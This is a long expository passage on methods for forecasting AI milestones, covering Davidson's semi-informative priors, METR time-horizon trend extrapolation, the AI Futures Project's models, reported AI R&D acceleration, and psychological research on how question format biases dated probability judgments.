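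Some of Davidson's computing estimates also drew on biology. One assumed that AGI would need between 10^21 arithmetic operations, about what a human brain performs in two weeks, and 10^41, an estimate for all nervous systems in evolutionary history. It put 80% of the probability between these limits, divided equally among the tenfold steps, and left 20% for larger amounts. The hazard rises with each step, as it does with any assumed maximum. The chance by 2036 is 15% with the smaller budget and 29% with the larger. Davidson recommended this kind of model to anyone confident of an upper limit, since the beta-geometric distribution has a long tail and cannot represent such a limit.

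### The 2021 forecast and its sensitivity

Davidson's results for AGI by the end of 2036 vary with the unit and the first-trial probability, which is 1/1000 a year in the low column, 1/300 in the central column and 1/100 in the high columns.

| Unit of trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
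| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The computing row also reflects the biological estimates and a range of budgets. To combine the rows, Davidson gave each unit equal initial weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then shifted weight away from the versions that had assigned the highest probability to AGI by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). According to Epoch AI, the combined curve reaches 10% around 2044 and does not reach 50% this century.

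The start date matters far less here than under Laplace's rule. With calendar years and a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to only 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC would cut it to 0.2%, but that counts a Bronze Age year the same as a modern one. If earlier years count in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern ones, and the chance is about 3%. The start date has more effect when the first-trial probability is high or the inputs grow fast, because the failures before 2020 are then more surprising. Counting from 2000 discards most of those failures, which raises the chance in the researcher row from 15% to 25%.

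The number of virtual successes also has little effect. Half a virtual success gives 3.6% and ten give 5.1%. The first-trial probability matters more, and Davidson thought reasonable people could differ on it by a factor of three or more in either direction. Tripling his central value gives 8.9%, and dividing it by three gives 1.6%. This choice, which depends on judgment about a few loosely comparable technologies, therefore changes the calendar-year forecast more than 64 years of evidence does.

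### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that inventions do not arrive through independent trials with a constant chance of success. AGI probably requires several earlier advances, so the chance of achieving it must have been much lower in 1957 than in 1990. Davidson agreed and built versions in which several separate goals must all be met. In these, the hazard starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. If the chance of success in the first century is kept at 25%, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one goal to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because the probability removed from the early years must be added to later ones.

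These versions assume only that at least one goal was still unmet in 2020. The forecast is much lower if several were unmet. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success by 2036 is 20% with one unmet goal and 0.8% with three independent ones. By 2120 the two chances are much closer in ratio, at 61% and 22%. Davidson left this calculation out of his estimate because it depends on a view about the state of AI, which the project set out to exclude.

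Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, objected that a simple curve is safer for estimating a median than for estimating low percentiles, and the chance by 2036 was a low percentile. If the probability is really concentrated around some future date, a curve that falls from the first year will be most wrong at the early end. Davidson answered doubts about the curve's shape by arguing that other reasonable curves would change the chance by 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster keeps the same view of the initial difficulty and of the growth in inputs. In his comparisons, a constant hazard gives 5.2% instead of 4.2%. The researcher-year calculation above also stays within that factor for 2036, but the same change of shape nearly triples the chance by 2056. A forecaster with evidence that the probability is concentrated around a future date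 would also reject Davidson's condition.

The model also includes no evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson described its output as what someone might reasonably believe after going into isolation in 1956 and learning each year only how much had gone into research and that AGI had not yet been built. He thought its near-term probabilities were too high because the systems of 2021 were still far from AGI. He therefore assumed that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025, which cut the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

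This kind of correction can only lower the forecast. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives a 2.6% chance by 2036, whether AI has stagnated since 2020 or come close to AGI. Davidson meant the number as a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence, and he listed expert surveys and a colleague's estimate of the computing power needed as reasons to raise it. Quoted alone as a forecast, the number leaves out most of what people now know about AI.

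Davidson's later work uses more of that other evidence. It includes a report on a "compute-centric framework", which bloggers were discussing by June 2023, according to *Tom Davidson*, an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The report starts from an estimate of the computing power that AGI would require and models how quickly spending, better chips and better algorithms could supply it as AI takes over part of the research. This approach requires a judgment about how far away AGI is, which Davidson avoided in 2021 by counting failures.

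## Models that extend a trend to a threshold

Many forecasting models start from a judgment about how far away the milestone is. The forecaster chooses a measure of ability, estimates how fast it is growing, decides what level would count as reaching the milestone, and calculates when the trend will reach that level.

The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has calculated for models going back to 2019. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long each task takes them. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier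 AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty. An agent usually completes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the time until it reaches a threshold is

doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

An agent with a horizon of 1.5 hours needs 2.4 doublings to reach 8 hours. That takes 17 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, the pace 80,000 Hours gives for the years before 2024, and ten months if it doubles every four months, the more recent pace.

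METR fits a steady doubling because an exponential curve matched the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also saw no sign of a slowdown.

An error in today's time horizon shifts the crossing date by a fixed amount, while an error in the doubling time matters more the further away the threshold is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating human completion times as uncertain. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, and a 10% error would move the crossing date by about one doubling time when ten doublings remain. So the past trend is fairly well measured, and it is less certain whether the trend will continue.

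Some doublings of the time horizon may also require more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who estimates the doubling time from models that were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range will predict later thresholds too early.

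### What doubt about the pace does to the hazard

Forecasters who use this method usually attach a range to the doubling time. In January 2026 the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes having forecast 24 hours for the end of that year (a doubling time of about 5.1 months), with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours (7.3 months) and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours (3.8 months). In February METR estimated a newer model's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. But METR's 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was too wide to show how far off the forecast was.

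If a threshold is ten doublings away and the median doubling time is six months, the median crossing date is five years from now. The table shows the hazard implied by two ranges of doubling time, each covering 80% of the probability. It assumes that the doubling time follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve.

| Years from now | Chance of crossing by then (3 to 12 months) | Hazard rate (3 to 12 months) | Hazard rate (2 to 18 months) |
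|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% a year | 8% a year |
| 2 | 5% | 9% a year | 15% a year |
| 3 | 17% | 19% a year | 18% a year |
| 5 | 50% | 30% a year | 19% a year |
| 8 | 81% | 33% a year | 17% a year |
| 15 | 98% | 30% a year | 14% a year |
| 20 | 99.5% | 27% a year | 12% a year |

The hazard starts near zero because only an implausibly fast pace could cover ten doublings in a year. It rises as enough time passes for more plausible paces to reach the threshold. It eventually falls because, after a long wait without a crossing, only slow paces remain plausible, and at those paces the crossing could still be many years away. Greater uncertainty about the pace makes the peak earlier and lower. The hazard falls more gently than in Davidson's models because trend extrapolation assumes that the threshold will eventually be reached.

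These hazards assume that the forecaster learns only that the crossing has not happened. In practice, every new measurement is evidence about the pace, so a forecaster can discover that the trend is slow long before the threshold date passes. This is an advantage over counting failures, as long as the threshold is right.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Some forecasters expect growth to be superexponential, meaning that the doubling time itself shrinks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before and the first takes T months, then n doublings take

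T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

This total never exceeds 10 × T, however large n is. If the first doubling takes six months, the curve reaches an infinite horizon after five years.

| Doublings needed | Years at a steady six months each | Years if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 20 | 4.9 |

Assuming that doubling times shrink shifts probability towards the early years. In the example above, with a first doubling of 3 to 12 months, it raises the chance of crossing the threshold within three years from 17% to 44%. The hazard peaks at about 50% a year after five years, instead of 33% after eight. The assumption also makes the forecast much less sensitive to the threshold. A forecaster who thinks the milestone needs 40 doublings expects it 15 years later than one who thinks it needs ten if doubling times are constant, but only 20 months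 later if they shrink.

### A different hazard rate: failure during a task

A threshold also needs a success rate, and in discussing success rates, researchers who study AI agents use "hazard rate" in a second sense. So far the term has meant the chance that a milestone arrives in a given period of calendar time. Here it means the chance that an agent makes a fatal mistake in the next minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time.

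Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work, so its 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Three stretches of work that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed 51% of the time, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or 0.322). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50% ones.

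Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, which means that the longer an agent works on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. The parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, noting that models' shape parameters mostly cluster around 0.6.

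With shape k, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon becomes 0.322 raised to the power 1/k. In a threshold model, this ratio translates into a delay between reaching a given task length at 50% success and reaching it at 80%.

| Assumed ratio | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 50% horizon that goes with an 80% horizon of 8 hours | Delay, at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
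| Constant failure rate | 32% | 25 hours | 11 months |
| One-fifth, as METR's 2025 paper found | 20% | 40 hours | 16 months |
| Falling failure rate, shape 0.6 | 15% | 53 hours | 19 months |

The falling rate may reflect differences among tasks more than agents' ability to recover from mistakes. Ord pointed out in his first paper that pooling tasks with different constant failure rates produces a falling rate, the same effect that lowers a forecaster's hazard rate when the difficulty is unknown. METR's data suggest that tasks differ a great deal. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes succeeded in all six attempts on a third of the tasks and failed all six on another third. If one constant rate applied to all these tasks, the agent would succeed in all six attempts on at most about 6% of them.

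The choice of curve matters most for milestones that demand high reliability. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fitted about equally well, each doing better for seven models. But according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. That gap is 4.3 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the two curves give dates 17 months apart, and the data don't favour either date.

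Neither finding shows whether the chance of reaching a milestone rises or falls over the years. An agent's failure rate can fall during a task while the milestone hazard rises, as that hazard does in the early rows of the lognormal table.

### Two LEAP answers about one trend

In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the LEAP panel answered two questions about METR's 80% horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists forecast the longest horizon by the end of 2026 and when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take human experts 8 hours or more. The table extends each group's first forecast at a steady pace and compares the result with its second.

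| Group | Median horizon for end of 2026 | Doubling time implied | 8 hours at that pace | Median date given for 8 hours | Doubling time after 2026 needed for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | September 2027 | 2030 | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | September 2027 | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | December 2027 | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

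The experts' two medians differ by more than two years, and the public's by about a decade. Uncertainty about the pace can't explain these gaps, because a wider range of doubling times spreads out the crossing dates, but the median crossing date still comes from the median doubling time.

An expected slowdown could in principle explain the gap. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written when horizons were growing about tenfold a year, argued that growth would probably return to its older pace of about threefold a year in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of computing budgets. Even at that pace, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach 8 hours in October 2027. The experts' date implies a doubling time at least four times as long as the one they expected for 2026. 80,000 Hours expects investment to stop growing at current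 rates around 2030, which is too late to explain the gap.

The limits of METR's test may be a better explanation for late forecasts. METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks in the suite in March, none longer than 30 hours. By the conversions above, an agent with an 80% horizon of 8 hours would have a 50% horizon of 25 to 53 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite in January, raising the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, but a month later METR (2026) described the larger suite as "nearly saturated" in a progress report. A panelist who doubted that METR could certify an 8-hour horizon soon might give a late date without expecting AI progress to slow.

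The wording may have added to the delay. Tasks that take "8 hours or more" include tasks that take a week, so a literal reader would require 80% success on work much harder than an 8-hour horizon implies.

The question format probably mattered too. One question asked for a quantity eight months ahead, and the other asked in what year something would happen. People may answer the first by adjusting a known figure and the second from a general sense of how far off the event is. The public's answers suggest this, since few members of the public can have had views about the limits of METR's task suite. But the Institute did not randomly assign different versions of the question, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed. As with the AGI answers, the medians are only a rough guide to any one person's views.

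On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, already close to the experts' median end-of-year forecast. If the horizon doubles steadily from there, it reaches 8 hours in late October 2026 at four months per doubling, or in late February 2027 at seven. A date of 2030 now requires either a sharp slowdown or a long failure to measure the result.

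### The AI Futures Project's model

The best-known threshold model was used for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and another 40% to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They then shortened the forecast to account for AI speeding up its own development.

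Two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, set very different thresholds for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought it would need an 80% horizon of ten years of human work, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Before any allowance for AI-assisted research, these thresholds are 73 and 45 months away with steady doubling, and 37 and 29 months away on the superexponential curve. On the superexponential curve, an 80-fold disagreement about the threshold therefore changes the date by less than eight months.

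Critics objected that the choice of curve largely determined the forecast. With those values, the curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. When one reader changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved later, to 2035. The 10% figure strongly affected the results, but the model included no uncertainty about it. Critics also disputed the reasons for expecting any acceleration. The forecasters thought the step from one-month to two-month tasks was smaller than the step from one day to two. The critics replied that an amateur can complete a week-long project by following tutorials, while a year-long project requires years of experience.

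Lifland checked the main critique for errors before it was published. He agreed to drop one supporting argument, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, and his revised model of June 2025 gave the 10% figure a range. He still disagreed on broader questions of method. A curve that reaches infinity can also be defended in principle, because an AI that could do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and steady doubling never produces one.

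That defence makes it reasonable to expect growth to speed up at some point, but it doesn't justify the specific date that the 10% rule implies. The measurements offer little support for that rule. METR's exponential fitted better than a hyperbola up to March 2025. Above 30 minutes, Fithian's estimates of task difficulty rise almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of time adds about as much difficulty as the last. The fastest growth since March 2025 does suggest a shorter doubling time, but a single change of pace fits that as well as a continuing acceleration does. Lifland's own median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes.

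The project has since replaced its model and changed its forecasts several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and lowered the threshold from an 80% horizon of three years to one year.

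At a constant doubling time, reaching a threshold of three working years (6,000 hours) from the 1.5 hours of that April takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old pace. The faster pace removes 18 months and the lower threshold another six. The remaining 42 months end in autumn 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median, so the difference has to come from the parts of the model in which growth speeds up.

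By August 2026 the forecasters no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. They didn't know which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and they disagreed about how superexponential the trend would be. They added two other trends, company revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and gave uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 for an automated coder, and he estimated that the excess over 1 doubled every five months. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to spring 2028. Setting the threshold at 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. Forecasters still have to guess the threshold, but a wrong guess now changes the forecast far less than it did with time horizons.

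### Acceleration at Anthropic

All of these models assume that the trend's recent pace is known. METR challenged that assumption in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used the company's internal data and concluded that the abilities of its models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

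In a model with a constant doubling time, doubling the pace once halves the time left to reach the threshold. Ten doublings take five years at six months each, and two and a half years at three months each. If the pace keeps rising, the remaining time is shorter still.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, proposes a mechanism for a continuing rise. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic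 staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

More capable AI could then speed up research further and shorten the next doubling. By the same argument, however, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new pace, because the human workforce grows no faster than before. Doubling times therefore shrink only if AI's help grows faster than research gets harder, and a doubled pace over one year doesn't establish that.

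Lifland and colleagues treated the report as the largest single reason for their November revision and translated it into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they reran the full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the median later, because it implied that AI's contribution was growing more slowly.

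The February date deserves less confidence than the others. It comes from a small share of the simulations, in a model that had just failed to predict what it was meant to predict, and the team had not yet settled on an explanation. The simple extrapolations are easier to follow, but most of them rely on data from Anthropic, some of it staff members' estimates of their own productivity, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

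A trend in tasks that a computer can check may also cross its threshold well before the milestone arrives. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer tests of public models. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress continued on the checkable tasks, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. An automated researcher would need the judgment to design useful ones.

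*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a related argument using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons in OpenAI's internal work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. The comparison may overstate the gap, because some real requests are impossible to complete. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

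A 33-fold gap between horizons on benchmarks and in real work equals about five doublings. At four months per doubling, the gap delays a milestone by about 20 months if both horizons grow at the same rate. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay lengthens every month, and a forecaster would need to estimate a separate doubling time for real work.

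## Laboratory and tournament studies of dated judgments

A threshold model contains a single probability curve, so a date and a probability taken from the same run are always consistent. Most survey respondents have no such curve in mind and work out an answer on the spot. Psychologists have studied for decades how the form of a question affects such answers. Their questions mostly concerned regimes, wars, illnesses and numerical series, so applying the results to AI requires checking whether they hold for experts, over decades and for events without precedent.

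### Insensitivity to the length of the window

The Good Judgment Project was a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research arm of US intelligence. In early 2012, during the uprising in Syria, it asked one randomly chosen group how likely Bashar al-Assad's government was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was to fall within six. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that the two groups would give about the same number. In his account, people replace a hard question with an easier one that has no time limit, such as how shaky the regime looks.

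Ordinary participants gave the regime a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. Under a constant hazard, a 40% chance within three months implies 64% within six. Someone who held both of the ordinary groups' answers would think that if the regime survived the first three months, it had less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three.

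At a constant hazard, the superforecasters' 15% for three months implies 28% for six months, slightly more than the 24% they gave. This difference may not be an error, because a forecaster who is unsure of the regime's strength should expect the hazard to fall over time. Nobody saw both versions of the question, so the superforecasters probably considered other windows without being prompted.

This example is unusually stark. On the project's other test questions, ordinary forecasters raised their probabilities for longer windows, though not by enough. Accounts of the experiment also differ. In a 2015 talk published by Edge, Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Barbara Mellers, described the windows as six and twelve months.

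This effect can distort any date an analyst calculates from the answer to an AI deadline question. Suppose researchers give a milestone a 20% chance whether the question says five years or ten. Assuming a constant hazard, the analyst would put the median 15.5 years away in the first case and 31 years away in the second, although the researchers' beliefs were the same.

Practice may reduce the effect. The project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into teams each year, and Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that these superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, list sensitivity to time, region and quantity among the skills superforecasters acquired. They also gave 173 superforecasters,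 75 ordinary forecasters and 92 students tests of other kinds of consistency, and the superforecasters did as well as the others or better. None of those tests varied a deadline. In the LEAP survey, superforecasters' answers about METR's time horizon were also more consistent than the experts' or the public's. Most AI researchers who fill in a survey have had none of this kind of practice or feedback in forecasting.

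### Experts and longer windows

Some evidence covers expert forecasts over decades. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

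These forecasters judged all three windows together, and the instructions reminded them that cumulative risk cannot fall. This made coherent answers much easier to give than in the Syrian experiment. Respondents in the fixed-years half of ESPAI also each answer for several years. On average, the forecasters' estimates rose by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by another 8 between 10 and 25.

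Tetlock and colleagues then extended each person's five-year answer at a constant hazard and compared the result with the 10- and 25-year answers the person had given. The average gap was 8 percentage points, compared with 10 for a cruder rule that adds the five-year probability again for every further five years. Where the five-year answer was 10% or higher, most people's later answers fell below the constant-hazard curve.

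The researchers suggest that people anchor on their first number and adjust too little, and they reject the alternative explanation that the real risk changed over those years. But a constant hazard is the right standard only for someone who knows the rate. Under the gamma mixture used earlier, a 20% chance within five years implies 56% within 25, not 67%, so some of the shortfall may be reasonable doubt about the rate. The answer scale also makes the results harder to interpret. Forecasters answered in steps of 10% and rounded small probabilities down, so 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who believed 4% had to write zero, although a 4% chance every five years compounds to 18% over 25.

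In 1997 the forecasters also judged the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. The table compares the average answers of the 11 proliferation specialists and the 23 other forecasters with the probabilities implied by each group's 10-year answer at a constant hazard rate.

| | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
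|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' answers | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Constant hazard from their 10-year answer | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Other forecasters' answers | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Constant hazard from their 10-year answer | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The specialists' averages imply a nearly constant hazard over a century. The other forecasters' answers imply a hazard of 1.4% a year in the first decade and 0.4% a year in the next 15 years. The groups nearly agree about the century and differ mainly about the first ten years. AI forecasters could likewise agree about 2100 while disagreeing about 2030, partly because some reduce their probabilities more than others do for a short window.

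Averaging may cause part of the other forecasters' pattern, because a mixture of different constant hazard rates has a falling hazard rate. Across the proliferation and border questions, expertise had no significant effect on how far people strayed from the constant-hazard curve, although proliferation specialists came closest to it.

Coherence over time also differs from accuracy. The forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to borders, so their errors had no common direction. A forecaster whose five-year probability is too high can be closer to the truth at 25 years by failing to raise it. For AI, the study's results imply that forecasters' curves will be too flat, with probabilities for distant deadlines too low relative to those for near ones. The results don't show whether the whole curve will be too early or too late.

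The specialists' low probabilities of nuclear war scored better than the others' because no nuclear war occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed the ranking. For a milestone that can happen only once, good scores in the years without it are weak evidence that a forecaster's hazard rate was right.

### Supplied values and supplied probabilities

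For other uncertain quantities, decision analysts have compared fixing the values, as a deadline question does, with fixing the probabilities. They often use a probability wheel, a spinner with a coloured sector. The person chooses between betting that the wheel will stop on the colour and betting that the quantity will fall below some value. When the probability is fixed, the sector stays the same size and the analyst changes the value until the person prefers neither bet. When the value is fixed, the analyst infers the probability from the person's choices.

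Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, found a slight but consistent advantage for asking people for probabilities at fixed values rather than values at fixed probabilities. Participants' cumulative probabilities were more likely to rise with the value, as they should, and the estimated points on the distribution were more accurate and precise. The fixed-value method was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

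This is a modest argument for preferring deadline questions, which give the later dates in ESPAI. But a slight advantage in accuracy doesn't explain why one format's median was twice as far away as the other's in 2023. ESPAI respondents also type numbers instead of choosing between bets, and a milestone, unlike most quantities, may have no value to estimate because it may never happen. Supplying years doesn't prevent inconsistent answers either, since some ESPAI respondents gave lower probabilities for later dates in this format.

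In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues cited a 2013 conference paper by Joe Tidwell, Thomas Wallsten and Don Moore and a 2016 article by Wallsten and three colleagues as evidence that the two formats produce different answers. They did not cite Abbas and colleagues. Counting that study would justify giving the deadline answers only somewhat more than half the weight, because nobody knows whether its result carries over from ordinary quantities to dates decades away.

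### Options on the questionnaire

People who divide probability among listed options tend to spread it too evenly. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed this in five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They proposed that people start from an equal split and adjust too little, so their answers change when the same possibilities are divided differently, an effect called partition dependence. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

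Years supplied in a deadline question can act like such options. The 2016 ESPAI used 10, 25 and 50 years, according to Grace and colleagues, which divides the future into four stretches, the last running from year 50 to never. Splitting the probability equally among them gives a 25% chance by year 10, 50% by year 25 and 75% by year 50. With 5, 10 and 20 years, an equal split would have put the median at year 10. A strong pull toward an equal split would make respondents' median follow the middle year on the questionnaire.

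That pull can't explain why the fixed-years half gave later dates in 2016. The median for HLMI from the two halves combined was 45 years away, and the fixed-years half's median was later still, so a pull towards year 25 would have made its dates earlier. Some respondents may instead treat each deadline as a choice between "by then" and "not by then", and drift towards 50% every time. That would raise probabilities for near deadlines and lower high ones for distant deadlines, flattening the curve much as insensitivity to the window does.

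Knowledge weakens the pull, so it should be strongest for milestones that people know little about, including most distant ones. A survey could measure the pull by randomly giving each respondent one of two sets of years and comparing the two groups' probabilities for a year that appears in both.

### Detail makes an event seem likelier

People can also judge an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler called this unpacking in *Support Theory* (1994). In one of their experiments, students estimated on average a 58% chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

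Experts' separate judgments of each outcome can also add up to more than 100%, even when the outcomes are periods of time. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Donald Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a heart attack patient to physicians. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten. Exactly one of these must happen, but the four groups' average probabilities added up to 164%. If separate groups of AI researchers judged the chance that a milestone arrives in 2027–2030, in the 2030s, in the 2040s, and later or never, their answers would probably also exceed 100%. A respondent who judged all four periods would notice the excess.

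In the talk published by Edge, Tetlock used a related example from forecaster training. One question is about a flood that kills at least 1,000 people in North America within thirty years, and another is about such a flood caused by an earthquake that breaks a dam. The dam disaster is a special case of the flood, so it cannot be more likely, but it makes a better story. Tetlock warned that scenarios can lead people to assign too much probability to too many possibilities.

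Unpacking should shift probabilities towards whichever side the question describes in more detail. A detailed account of one route to advanced AI, such as *AI 2027*, may therefore raise readers' probabilities for a near deadline, and a list of ways in which progress could stall may lower them. The shift can probably be larger for an unprecedented event, since forecasters have no past frequency to check their total against.

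### Underestimating exponential growth

Forecasters can misjudge exponential growth before they estimate any probabilities. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked for its value five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 every year, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks of this kind, two-thirds of participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth did not help.

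Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast reported in 2020 that Americans made the same mistake about the coronavirus, perceiving its early spread as roughly linear. Telling people to avoid the mistake improved their estimates, unlike in the earlier experiments.

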